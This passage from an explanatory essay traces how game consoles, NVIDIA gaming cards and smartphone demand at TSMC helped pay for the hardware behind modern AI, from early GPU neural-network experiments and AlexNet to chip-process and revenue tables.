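If Sony earned $10 from each game, it would have broken even on a 60-gigabyte console only after the buyer bought 24 games. Few people buy that many. The plan depended on the same chips becoming cheaper to make over the console's long life, which they did. By late 2009 iSuppli estimated that a slimmer model, priced at $299, cost $336 to make, and in 2010 Sony said it was making a profit on the hardware. Sony eventually sold more than 80 million of the consoles.

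The subsidy went to anyone who bought the machine, including people who bought no games. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory finished a supercomputer built around more than 1,700 PlayStation 3s. Earlier that year, Sony had removed the option to install another operating system, citing security, so new buyers could no longer use the console this way.

Not every console maker sold at a loss. Nintendo's Wii, also released in November 2006, used older and cheaper chips, and Nintendo profited from each one from the start. Sony was more cautious with the PlayStation 4, which the market researcher IHS estimated cost $381 to make when it went on sale for $399 in 2013. Game sales therefore paid for some of the computing power in people's homes, but the largest subsidies lasted only a few years, and the prices of most later consoles came close to covering their costs.

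### How fast gaming cards improved

The table shows NVIDIA's top gaming cards from the first card with unified processors to the RTX 5090, released in 2025. Speeds are peak rates for 32-bit ("single-precision") arithmetic, and prices are US list prices at launch.

| Card | Launch | Peak speed, teraFLOP/s | Price | Growth in speed per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | Nov 2006 | 0.35 | $599 | |
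| GeForce GTX 580 | Nov 2010 | 1.58 | $499 | 46% |
| GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | Mar 2017 | 11.3 | $699 | 37% |
| GeForce RTX 3090 | Sep 2020 | 35.6 | $1,499 | 38% |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | Jan 2025 | 104.8 | $1,999 | 28% |

Peak speed rose about 300-fold in 18.2 years. The annual growth rate is 300^(1/18.2) − 1, or 37%, which means that speed doubled every 2.2 years. (NVIDIA rated the 8800 GTX at 0.52 teraFLOP/s by counting an extra multiplication that programs could rarely use. Starting from that figure, growth is 34% a year.)

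The real improvement is smaller for several reasons. A top card now costs more than three times as much, while inflation alone would have raised the price from $599 to only about $940, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed. The RTX 5090 also draws up to 575 watts, nearly four times as much as the 8800 GTX. Memory bandwidth rose only 21-fold, from 86 to 1,792 gigabytes per second. The speed figures for 2020 and after also overstate how fast the newer cards run games, because cards reach those peaks only when a game needs no whole-number arithmetic, which half of the 32-bit circuits in the RTX 3090 and all of those in the RTX 5090 also have to do.

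Even so, players can use the extra speed. At 3,840 × 2,160 pixels and 60 frames per second, the RTX 5090 could in theory perform about 200,000 operations on each pixel, 20 times the figure in the earlier example.

### When data centres overtook games

NVIDIA reports its revenue by type of customer, which shows when games stopped being its main business. Its financial years end on the last Sunday in January, so fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025. The figures below come from its commentaries for fiscal 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026.

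| Fiscal year | Gaming, $ billion | Data centres, $ billion | Gaming as a share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 59% |
| 2019 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 53% |
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 47% |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 46% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 34% |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 17% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 9% |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 7% |

NVIDIA's data-centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2020, at $1.74 billion against $1.65 billion, as TechPowerUp reported. Smith (2020), in *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings*, credited sales of the A100, a data-centre GPU, and NVIDIA's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The Next Platform calculated that without Mellanox, data-centre revenue would have been about $1.22 billion, well below gaming revenue. Gaming still brought in more than data centres over that full year and the next.

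NVIDIA's data-centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue for a full year in fiscal 2023, which is mostly calendar 2022. Gaming revenue fell 27% that year, but data centres would have led even without the fall, because their $15.0 billion exceeded gaming's record $12.5 billion from the year before. Cryptocurrency miners had inflated that record by buying gaming cards, though NVIDIA said it had "limited visibility" into how many.

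The slump seems to have been the result of oversupply. NVIDIA's inventory rose from $2.6 billion to $5.2 billion during fiscal 2023 while its revenue was flat, and its gross margin fell from 64.9% to 56.9%. The inventory included data-centre products, so gaming cards may not account for all of the increase. But NVIDIA attributed the next year's recovery in gaming revenue partly to its partners' inventories returning to normal, which suggests that shops and card makers had been holding too many cards.

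Gaming revenue reached a record $16.0 billion in fiscal 2026, almost four times the figure for fiscal 2017. Its share of total revenue fell sharply because data-centre revenue grew more than 200-fold over the same nine years. About $31 billion of the data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026 came from networking equipment, but the remaining $162 billion was ten times gaming revenue.

NVIDIA stopped reporting gaming revenue separately in 2026. It now combines all revenue from outside data centres in a category called Edge Computing, which it describes as including PCs, games consoles and workstations. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment* compared eight quarters reported both ways and confirmed that the new category is the sum of the old gaming, professional graphics, automotive and "OEM and other" lines.

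In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion, with $107.6 billion from data centres and $8.2 billion from Edge Computing, the category that includes gaming. Gaming made up 72% of Edge Computing revenue in fiscal 2026 and 64% in the last quarter of that year, so it probably accounted for between $5 billion and $6 billion of the $8.2 billion, or about 5% of the company's revenue. NVIDIA now gets more revenue from data centres in two weeks than it got from gaming in all of fiscal 2023.

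## Did AI depend on hardware built for games?

Researchers began running neural networks on gaming cards in the early 2000s, because the cards were cheap and because drawing a picture and running a neural network need similar arithmetic. Researchers later used gaming cards to train several of the networks that set off the current boom in AI. But other chips can do the same arithmetic, so it is unclear whether games made modern AI possible or only made it arrive sooner.

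### Why a chip for pixels suits a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. When a layer processes several images at once, the sums form a matrix multiplication:

y(i, j) = w(i, 1) × x(1, j) + w(i, 2) × x(2, j) + … + w(i, N) × x(N, j)

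Here w(i, k) is the weight that neuron i gives to input k, x(k, j) is input k for image j, and y(i, j) is the sum that neuron i calculates for image j. As with pixels, no sum depends on any other in the same layer. A layer with 1,000 neurons calculates 100,000 sums for a batch of 100 images, and a GPU can work on thousands of them at once.

The chip also uses each number many times. In this example it reads 1 million weights and 100,000 inputs, writes 100,000 results and does about 200 million operations, or 167 for each number it reads or writes. With a single image the figure would be about two, as it is for a language model serving one user.

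Networks that recognise images usually contain convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image to look for the same pattern at every position. A programmer can turn this into a matrix multiplication by copying the patch of image at each position into its own column of a matrix. This takes extra memory, because overlapping patches repeat the same pixels, but it lets the programmer use existing fast code for matrix multiplication. *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) reproduces timings for a typical image-recognition network, in which the layers that run as matrix multiplications took 95% of the time on a GPU and 89% on a CPU.

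### Disguising calculations as graphics

Until 2007 a programmer could use a GPU only by translating the problem into graphics operations, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues recall in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, did this for a network that found text in images:

1. They stored the weights in one texture and the inputs in another.
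2. They told the GPU to draw a rectangle covering the whole screen, in which each pixel stood for one sum.
3. The vertex shader attached texture coordinates to the corners of the rectangle. The GPU filled in the coordinates between the corners, so that pixel (i, j) pointed to row i of the weights and column j of the inputs.
4. The pixel shader multiplied the row by the column, added up the products and wrote the result as the pixel's colour.
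5. A second rectangle added a constant to each sum and applied the neuron's function. The finished picture then served as the input texture for the next layer.

The multiplication took only 6% of the GPU's time, while 88% went on packing the data into textures.

Oh and Jung used the GPU only to run a trained network. Training was harder, as Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) found in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* when they trained a two-layer network to read handwritten digits. A pixel shader could not read the result for a neighbouring pixel, so a long sum took several passes, each adding up parts of the previous pass's output. One training step used about twenty shaders. ATI's Radeon X800 also calculated with 24-bit numbers, and rounding partly erased the many tiny adjustments that training makes to the weights. The resulting network made about twice as many errors as one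 trained on a CPU. NVIDIA's GeForce 6800 Ultra used 32-bit numbers and matched the CPU's accuracy.

Chellapilla, Puri and Simard used the patch-copying trick to extend the method to convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). They tested it on the ten digits and a set of 94 Latin characters, according to OpenGenus.

Ian Buck, one of Steinkraus's co-authors, had meanwhile worked with colleagues at Stanford University on Brook, which they published in 2004. It let programmers write a small function and apply it to a long stream of data. KubeDojo's *The Graphics Hack* describes Brook as an abstraction over the graphics hardware. Programmers no longer had to think about triangles, but their programs still ran as shaders and had the same limits.

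### CUDA and larger networks

Buck moved to NVIDIA, which announced CUDA in 2006 and released it in 2007. CUDA is a version of the C programming language for GPUs, with software that runs programs directly on the chip's processors. It worked on ordinary gaming cards, starting with the GeForce 8800 series. *High Performance Computing and Computational Intelligence Applications with MultiChaos Perspective* (Perri, Simonetti and colleagues, 2022) notes that this made it easy for consumers to use too.

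The hardware had changed as well. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes a GeForce GTX 280 with 240 processors in 30 groups of eight. The processors in each group could exchange results through 16 kilobytes of fast shared memory, so a program could now finish a long sum in a single pass. Graphics programs of the time had little need for this, so buyers of gaming cards helped to pay for a feature that mainly served other users.

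Raina and colleagues wanted to train a network with 100 million parameters on unlabelled images, while similar published networks had 1.6 to 3.8 million. Training would have taken several weeks on a CPU but took about a day on the GTX 280. They doubted that a cluster of CPUs would help much, because each adjustment to the weights depends on the one before. Splitting the examples between machines would change the method.

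Speed did not guarantee good results. In April 2009 Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, wrote a convolutional network in CUDA that sorted small colour photographs into ten categories. It trained in about 20 minutes but was right only 58% of the time (Krizhevsky, 2009, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*). Krizhevsky's best result with other methods was about 65%.

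Cireşan and colleagues had more success with an old, simple method. They trained ordinary neural networks of up to 12 million weights on handwritten digits, distorting the images slightly each time so that a network rarely trained on the same one twice. Their best network took 114.5 hours to train and misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with the previous record of 0.39%.

| Experiment | Graphics hardware | Task | Reported speed-up over a CPU |
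|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Radeon 9700 Pro | Finding text in images | 20 |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Learning digits | up to 3.3 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Card programmed with pixel shaders | Recognising characters | 3.1–4.1 |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | GeForce GTX 280 | Learning patterns in photographs | 12–72 |
| Krizhevsky, 2009 | Card programmed with CUDA | Recognising objects | 125–150 (convolutions only) |
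| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GeForce GTX 280 | Learning digits | 40 |

These figures depend heavily on the quality of the CPU program. Steinkraus and colleagues also tried Intel's tuned mathematics library, which made their Pentium 4 train 2.2 times as fast. Compared with that version, the graphics card was only 1.5 times as fast, and it was slower for a small network. Similarly, Chellapilla and colleagues got a speed-up of 2.4 to 3.0 times from better CPU code alone, which leaves the GPU about a third faster.

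The largest speed-up in the table also shrinks when the GPU is compared with a more efficient CPU program. Krizhevsky's filter sizes and timings imply that the GPU did about 240 gigaFLOP/s and the CPU about 2. The CPU, a 2.4-gigahertz Core 2 Duo, had a theoretical peak of 38 gigaFLOP/s. A program running at half that speed would have cut the GPU's lead to about 13-fold. Raina and colleagues used a tuned library, but their GPU's peak speed was less than 20 times their CPU's, so part of their 72-fold gain must have come from inefficient use of the CPU. A realistic advantage for the hardware of 2009 is probably 10- to 20-fold. That was still a large gain for a card costing a few hundred dollars, and far more than the shader experiments had achieved.

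### AlexNet

In 2012 a neural network trained on gaming cards changed the field. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network, now known as AlexNet, which learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million examples. A variant won that year's ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

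AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580s, a gaming card whose standard version had cost $499 at launch. The network did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the neurons on each card and had the cards exchange results only at certain layers. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the GPUs' memory and by how long they were willing to wait for training to finish. They expected better results from faster GPUs and larger datasets.

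The cards were only part of the reason for the network's success. A simpler neuron function made a small test network learn six times as fast, a gain roughly equal to several years of progress in gaming cards. Dropout randomly switched off half the neurons in some layers during training to keep the network from merely memorising its examples. The winning entry also averaged the predictions of several networks, so it took more computation than the single six-day run.

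### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve gaming cards

Google built a large network without GPUs in the same year. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a network with 1 billion connections could learn to detect faces from 10 million unlabelled images. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores.

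A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment at Stanford on three machines with four GeForce GTX 680 gaming cards each. Their network had a very similar design and 1.8 billion parameters, a size that took a couple of days to train. The neuron that responded most strongly to faces distinguished images with a face from those without one with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing.

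On these figures, one gaming card did the work of about 1,300 CPU cores, but that ratio greatly overstates the difference between the chips. Coates and colleagues put a GTX 680 at about 1 teraFLOP/s with well-written code. If a server core of the time peaked at 20 gigaFLOP/s, the twelve cards had the arithmetic speed of 600 cores. Google's cluster had a theoretical speed about 27 times higher but took at least as long.

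Most of that gap probably came from communication and software. Coates and colleagues calculate that sending 250 million parameters (1 gigabyte) between machines over an ordinary network would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU needs only milliseconds to calculate how one image should change them. So they connected their machines with InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, which could in theory send the same data in about 0.14 seconds. They also rearranged the neural network so that the neurons in each block took input from the same part of the image. Their first program had reached 300 gigaFLOP/s per card, and after this change the main calculation ran at 885.

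The replication therefore depended on supercomputing equipment as well as gaming cards. Having enough hardware to train a larger network also did not guarantee better results. Coates and colleagues went on to train a network with 11 billion parameters on 16 machines in about three days, but its best face-detecting neuron scored 86.5%, slightly worse than the smaller network's.

### How AI chips left gaming behind

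NVIDIA had sold GPUs for scientific computing since the mid-2000s, and at first they closely resembled its gaming cards. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how the two diverged.

In 2016, NVIDIA began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its data-centre GPUs. HBM chips are stacked right next to the processor and have a very wide connection to it. Gaming cards kept GDDR, a cheaper type of memory with a narrower connection. In the same year, NVIDIA introduced NVLink, which lets GPUs exchange data much faster than through a PC's standard expansion slots. Faster links help AI training, which spreads one job over many GPUs, but they do little for games, which normally run on one.

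In 2017 NVIDIA added tensor cores to its GPUs. These are circuits that only multiply and add small matrices. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. A first-generation tensor core did 64 of each per cycle, enough to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) lists the V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, at 125 teraFLOP/s with them and 31 without, both in 16-bit arithmetic. For the B200, released in 2024, the figures are 2,250 and 80.

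The B200 and the RTX 5090 gaming card belong to the same generation of NVIDIA designs. The B200's matrix and memory speeds below come from Dongarra and colleagues, and the other figures are NVIDIA's specifications.

| | RTX 5090 (gaming) | B200 (AI) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed, teraFLOP/s | 105 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 16-bit matrix speed, teraFLOP/s | 210 | 2,250 | 11 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 32 | 180 | 6 |
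| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.8 | 8.0 | 4 |
| Link to other chips, terabytes per second | 0.13 | 1.8 | 14 |

The gaming card is actually faster at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The AI chip's advantages are in matrix arithmetic and in moving data.

NVIDIA's data-centre and gaming lines have also improved at different rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of its best data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.4 years and their 32-bit speed every 1.7 years, counting tensor cores. The 32-bit speed of its top gaming cards doubled every 2.2 years.

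NVIDIA's gaming and data-centre chips still have much in common. Both use the unified processors that NVIDIA introduced in 2006, arranged in groups with shared memory, and both run CUDA programs. NVIDIA can therefore spread the cost of its basic designs and software over both markets, though data centres now bring in most of the revenue. Some technology has also moved from data-centre chips to gaming cards, such as tensor cores in 2018.

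Google did not base its TPU on graphics hardware. The first version, which Google began using in its data centres in 2015, had a grid of 65,536 units that multiplied and added 8-bit numbers. At 700 million cycles per second, it could do 92 trillion operations per second (65,536 × 2 × 700 million). Each unit passed its result directly to the next, so the chip needed to access memory much less often. This version could only run networks that Google had already trained on other hardware. The second version, announced in 2017, could also train them.

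### Would AI have had its chips without games?

One argument that AI depended on games is that game sales paid for the development of GPUs. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) explains the progress of CPUs by a cycle in which sales pay for better chips and better chips attract more buyers. A specialised chip with few buyers cannot keep up, because its design costs are spread over few units and the next CPU soon erodes its lead. PCs drove this cycle for CPUs and games started a similar one for GPUs, but neural networks had no comparable market in the 2000s.

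The journal version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* puts numbers on this. It estimates the cost of making a specialised chip at about $80 million on the most advanced process in 2018, or $30 million on an older one. It then calculates how many chips the maker would have to produce before specialising beat simply buying new CPUs:

| Yearly improvement in CPUs | Chip 100 times as fast as a CPU | Chip twice as fast |
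|---|---|---|
| 48% (the peak years) | 83,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8% (2008–2013) | 15,000 | 81,000 |

Even Google's 2012 neural-network experiment, one of the largest that year, used only 1,000 machines. Putting one special chip in each would have required 1,000 chips, far below the most favourable figure in the table. On this model, a chip for neural networks would have been a bad investment in 2005 and probably still in 2012. Researchers who bought gaming cards avoided the problem because gamers had already paid for the design. The argument implies only that a dedicated chip had to wait until many people wanted to run neural networks. It leaves open what else might have created that demand.

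Researchers had also tried dedicated hardware and disliked it. Steinkraus and colleagues, one of whom had seen or joined several such projects, wrote that "using dedicated hardware to do machine learning typically ends up in disaster." The machines were expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years, and nobody else could run the software. A high-end graphics card, by contrast, cost $200 to $500, many programmers already had one, and the next generation would run the same code faster. Without games, GPUs might have remained parts for expensive graphics workstations, where they began, and far fewer students could have experimented with them.

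In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more broadly that an idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She counts neural networks among the winners, since researchers had worked out the main methods decades before they had hardware that could run them at a useful scale.

The early GPU experiments show this selection. Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out several popular methods for the GPU, including decision trees and support vector machines, because they needed too much access to memory, so neural networks remained. Researchers also adapted their networks to the chip. Krizhevsky trimmed the output of each filter from 33 × 33 to 32 × 32 because GPUs handle multiples of 32 better.

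But neural networks had some success without GPUs. Cireşan and colleagues list a convolutional network that set a record on handwritten digits in 2003, with an error rate of 0.40%, before anyone had published a GPU version. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) describes such networks as among the best for low-resolution images, but too slow to train on CPUs for large ones. Thompson and Spanuth therefore overgeneralise when they say that deep learning could not compete with other methods of image recognition before it moved to specialised chips. The evidence fits a narrower version of Hooker's argument, in which gaming cards let a method that already worked on small images work on large ones.

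TPUs are the clearest evidence that AI can do without gaming hardware. Google designed them around matrix multiplication from the start, and they train some of the largest models today. They are weaker evidence that AI would have advanced as soon without gaming hardware, because Google began to develop the first TPU in earnest in 2013, after gaming cards had helped to show that neural networks justified a dedicated chip.

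If games hadn't paid for parallel chips, supercomputing might have. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the world's fastest computer from late 2004 to 2008, combined tens of thousands of simple, low-power processors and had nothing to do with games. Scientific users also influenced GPUs. In 2008, NVIDIA added circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which games hardly need. But several of the alternatives in supercomputing also came partly from gaming. Roadrunner, which replaced Blue Gene/L at the top of the list, got most of its speed from a version of the PlayStation 3's Cell processor. Intel's Xeon Phi, a later competitor to NVIDIA's GPUs, grew out of a cancelled graphics chip. Without games, governments would probably have kept buying parallel machines, but few AI researchers could have afforded them.

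The remaining alternative was a cluster of ordinary CPUs, and a rough estimate shows what that would have required. AlexNet took two cards about 5.5 days, or 11 card-days. If one card equalled 20 well-programmed PCs, the top of the realistic range above, the same run would have taken 220 PC-days. Google's 1,000 machines could have finished it in a day even if communication took up three-quarters of their time. A university would have needed at least 40 PCs to finish in 5.5 days, costing perhaps $40,000 instead of about $1,000 for two cards, plus a fast network and software to coordinate them. AlexNet could therefore have been trained without GPUs in 2012. But this estimate covers only one training run, and AlexNet's designers had to train many networks to find one that worked so well.

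The length of the delay depends on who would have paid for the computers. Suppose researchers could afford only one PC and had to wait for CPUs to become 20 times as fast. That would have taken about 8 years at the old improvement rate of 48% a year, or 39 years at 8% a year. But a company with Google's resources would not have had to wait at all.

Google's 2012 experiment shows that one company was willing to spend heavily on neural networks using CPUs alone. It is limited evidence of what would have happened without gaming cards, because Andrew Ng, who took part in it, had also worked on Raina's GPU experiments three years earlier and so already had reason to believe that larger networks would work better. Without those results, Google might have started later or not run the experiment at all. Still, a world without gaming cards seems more likely to have delayed AI by several years than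 by several decades, since data centres were growing anyway and a rich company needed only one convincing result to justify building its own chip. The delay would probably have been longer for universities, which did much of the early work on cards that demand from gamers had made cheap.

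## What did smartphones do for chip manufacturing?

NVIDIA has no chip factories. Its data-centre GPUs are nearly always made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips for other firms. For most of the 2010s, TSMC earned more from phone chips than from any other kind, and phone makers were usually the first customers for its newest processes.

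### Twenty billion phones

| Year | Shipments, millions | Year | Shipments, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 120 | 2017 | 1,470 |
| 2008 | 140 | 2018 | 1,400 |
| 2009 | 170 | 2019 | 1,370 |
| 2010 | 300 | 2020 | 1,290 |
| 2011 | 490 | 2021 | 1,360 |
| 2012 | 730 | 2022 | 1,210 |
| 2013 | 1,020 | 2023 | 1,170 |
| 2014 | 1,300 | 2024 | 1,240 |
| 2015 | 1,440 | 2025 | 1,260 |
| 2016 | 1,470 | 2026 | 1,080 (forecast) |

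These rounded figures come from the market researchers Gartner (to 2010) and IDC (from 2011). They add up to about 20 billion smartphones. Shipments stopped growing around 2016, and since then most buyers have been replacing an older phone.

The number of smartphones in use kept rising for longer. It was roughly 200 million in 2007, if phones then lasted two years. Strategy Analytics, another market researcher, estimated it at 1 billion in late 2012 and about 4 billion in 2021. Shipments from 2023 to 2026 total 4.75 billion. The figure of 5 billion used earlier for mid-2026 is therefore plausible if the average phone lasts a little over four years, including its time with a second owner.

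Phones also became much faster. Apple said in 2016 that the iPhone 7's CPU was 120 times as fast as the first iPhone's and its GPU 240 times as fast. Those gains equal 68% and 81% a year, about twice the rate for NVIDIA's top gaming cards, though from a very low starting point. CPU gains then slowed to between 10% and 25% in most generations. Apple devoted more of the chip to neural-network circuits, whose rated speed rose from 0.6 trillion operations per second in 2017 to 35 trillion in 2023. Part of that increase probably comes from a switch to counting 8-bit operations.

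Most of the extra circuitry came from better manufacturing. Apple's A7 chip of 2013 had about 1 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor, and its A17 Pro of 2023 had 19 billion. Both chips measure about 1 square centimetre.

### Why phones need small transistors

A chip uses most of its power each time its transistors switch on or off. Engineers estimate this power as

P = C × V² × f

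where C is the capacitance (how much charge the switching parts hold at a given voltage), V is the supply voltage and f is how often they switch per second. Smaller transistors usually have less capacitance and can work at a lower voltage. If a new process cuts C by 15% and V by 10%, the same circuit at the same speed uses 31% less power (0.85 × 0.9² = 0.69).

A phone battery holds about 13 watt-hours. A processor drawing 3 watts would empty it in a little over four hours, and one drawing 31% less would take more than six. Heat is a second limit, because a phone has no fan and becomes uncomfortable to hold if it gives off more than a few watts for long. The designer of a desktop PC can add a bigger fan and let the graphics card draw hundreds of watts, but a phone designer has to find a more efficient chip.

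A new process also fits more circuits into the same space. According to Thomson Reuters' *Q4 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2020), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said its 5-nanometre process packed in 80% more logic than the 7-nanometre one and ran about 20% faster. (The nanometre figures no longer measure any part of the chip. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* describes them as marketing terms as much as technical ones.)

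Phone makers can afford this because the processor is a small part of the price of an expensive phone. An extra $20 for the chip is 2% of the price of a $1,000 phone, and Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year.

### Why a new process needs a large first customer

A foundry has to pay for years of research and a factory full of new machines before it can sell a single chip from a new process. At first, many of the chips it makes don't work. The yield is the share that do, and a simple model of it is

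yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Engineers lower D by tracing faults back to particular machines and steps, which takes data from a large number of wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry makes chips.

The table applies the formula to a phone chip of 1 square centimetre and an AI chip of 8 square centimetres, which is close to the largest that standard equipment can print. It assumes that a wafer costs $16,000 and holds 640 phone chips or 65 AI chips.

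| Defects per cm² | Phone chip: yield | Cost per working chip | AI chip: yield | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new process) | 61% | $41 | 2% | $13,000 |
| 0.1 (mature process) | 90% | $28 | 45% | $550 |

The phone chip is worth making from the start, while the AI chip becomes practical only after D has fallen. The difference is smaller in practice than in the model, because designers of large chips include spare processors and switch off the faulty ones. NVIDIA's H100, for example, uses 132 of its 144 processor groups. Even so, a customer with small chips and huge orders is much better suited to a new process, because it can sell the working chips while the foundry learns from the failed ones.

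### Apple and TSMC

Samsung, Apple's main rival in phones, made the iPhone's processors until 2014. Apple negotiated with TSMC about taking over the work but paused the talks in February 2011 to hear an offer from Intel, according to TSMC's founder, Morris Chang. AppleInsider reports that Apple's Tim Cook took about two months to choose TSMC.

Apple wanted a 20-nanometre process, which was not on TSMC's roadmap, according to the business school IMD. TSMC had to build the capacity before it knew whether the chips would sell. Apple's chief operating officer, Jeff Williams, later said that TSMC had invested $9 billion and had 6,000 people working around the clock to get a factory in Tainan running in 11 months (Taipei Times, 2017). IMD puts that sum at nearly half of TSMC's cash reserves. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts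 the investment at $10 billion.

TSMC invested $9 billion in manufacturing chips for Apple. Apple's A8 chip went on sale in the iPhone 6 in September 2014, and by 2017 the two companies had shipped more than 500 million chips together, which brought the investment to less than $18 per chip. The $9 billion was more than ten times NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2017, so AI chips could not have supported a factory like this at the time.

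Williams said Apple wanted leading-edge technology "at established technology kind of volumes", according to MacRumors' *Apple's Jeff Williams Speaks About Artificial Intelligence and More* (2017). He also said Apple and TSMC had decided that TSMC would make all new iPhone and iPad processors. However, Samsung made some of the A9 chips for the iPhone 6s in 2015. Apple's yearly launches gave TSMC a regular deadline and a predictable burst of orders. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple's annual spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025. Apple's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 9% to a peak of 25%, then settled at 20%.

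Apple's share of a new process is larger. According to *Apple-TSMC*, Apple has taken more than half of the output at the launch of every major process since 20 nanometres, and nearly all of it in some cases. *Apple-TSMC* concludes that Apple in effect funded the learning that raised yields. Apple's orders probably did provide the volume needed for that learning, but it is less certain that Apple paid for it. The Information reported in 2023 that TSMC was charging Apple only for the 3-nanometre chips that worked, so TSMC bore the cost of the faulty ones. TSMC could afford such terms because it expected Apple's orders to fill the factory for years.

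Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, went further in Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*, suggesting that TSMC would still not be a viable leading-edge foundry without Apple. As a competitor, Gelsinger had some reason to credit the customer instead of TSMC's engineers. But Intel's own leading-edge factories, funded by sales of PC and server chips, made few chips for other companies. Phone orders therefore helped finance leading-edge factories open to any chip designer, which NVIDIA and Google needed and Intel did not offer.

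### Phones first, AI chips later

| TSMC process | First iPhone chip | First NVIDIA data-centre GPU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | A8, September 2014 | none | |
| 16 nm | A9, September 2015 | P100, mid-2016 | 9 months |
| 10 nm | A11, September 2017 | none | |
| 7 nm | A12, September 2018 | A100, May 2020 | 20 months |
| 5 nm | A14, October 2020 | H100, autumn 2022 | 2 years |
| 3 nm | A17 Pro, September 2023 | Rubin, 2026 | about 3 years |

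The table counts close variants as one process. NVIDIA made the H100, for example, on a "4-nanometre" version of the 5-nanometre process.

AI chips benefited even from the two TSMC processes that NVIDIA skipped, the 20-nanometre and the 10-nanometre. TSMC's 16-nanometre process kept much of the 20-nanometre wiring and changed the transistors. TSMC used the 10-nanometre process, whose chips went almost entirely into phones, partly to learn how to raise yields before moving to 7 nanometres, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Q4*. By the end of 2019, the 10-nanometre process brought in only 1% of TSMC's wafer revenue.

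Phone chips were also the first large-scale use of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. EUV light can print finer lines because its wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the older light. Wei described N7+, an improved 7-nanometre process, as the industry's first high-volume production with EUV. Its best-known early product was a 2019 phone processor from the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC then used EUV extensively in its 5-nanometre process, which was used to make the H100.

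TSMC earned about NT$770 billion (roughly $26 billion) from its 5-nanometre process family in the two years to the end of 2022, according to its annual report. Nvidia's H100 AI chip had only just gone on sale by then, so most of that money must have come from phones, PCs and other products.

Other AI chips adopted new processes sooner. AMD launched a 7-nanometre data-centre GPU, the MI50, in November 2018, only two months after the A12 went on sale, and a 3-nanometre one in mid-2025. A new process was less of a problem for the MI50 because its area was about 3.3 square centimetres, compared with 8.3 for the A100. TSMC also did not develop these processes for phones alone. The first customer designs it received for 5 nanometres, in 2019, included chips for both phones and high-performance computing.

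### The change in TSMC's revenue

TSMC divides its revenue by the type of product its chips go into, which it calls a platform.

| Period | Smartphones | High-performance computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49% | 30% |
| 2020 | 48% | 33% |
| 2021 | 44% | 37% |
| 2022 | 39% | 41% |
| 2023 | 38% | 43% |
| 2024 | 35% | 51% |
| 2025 | 29% | 58% |
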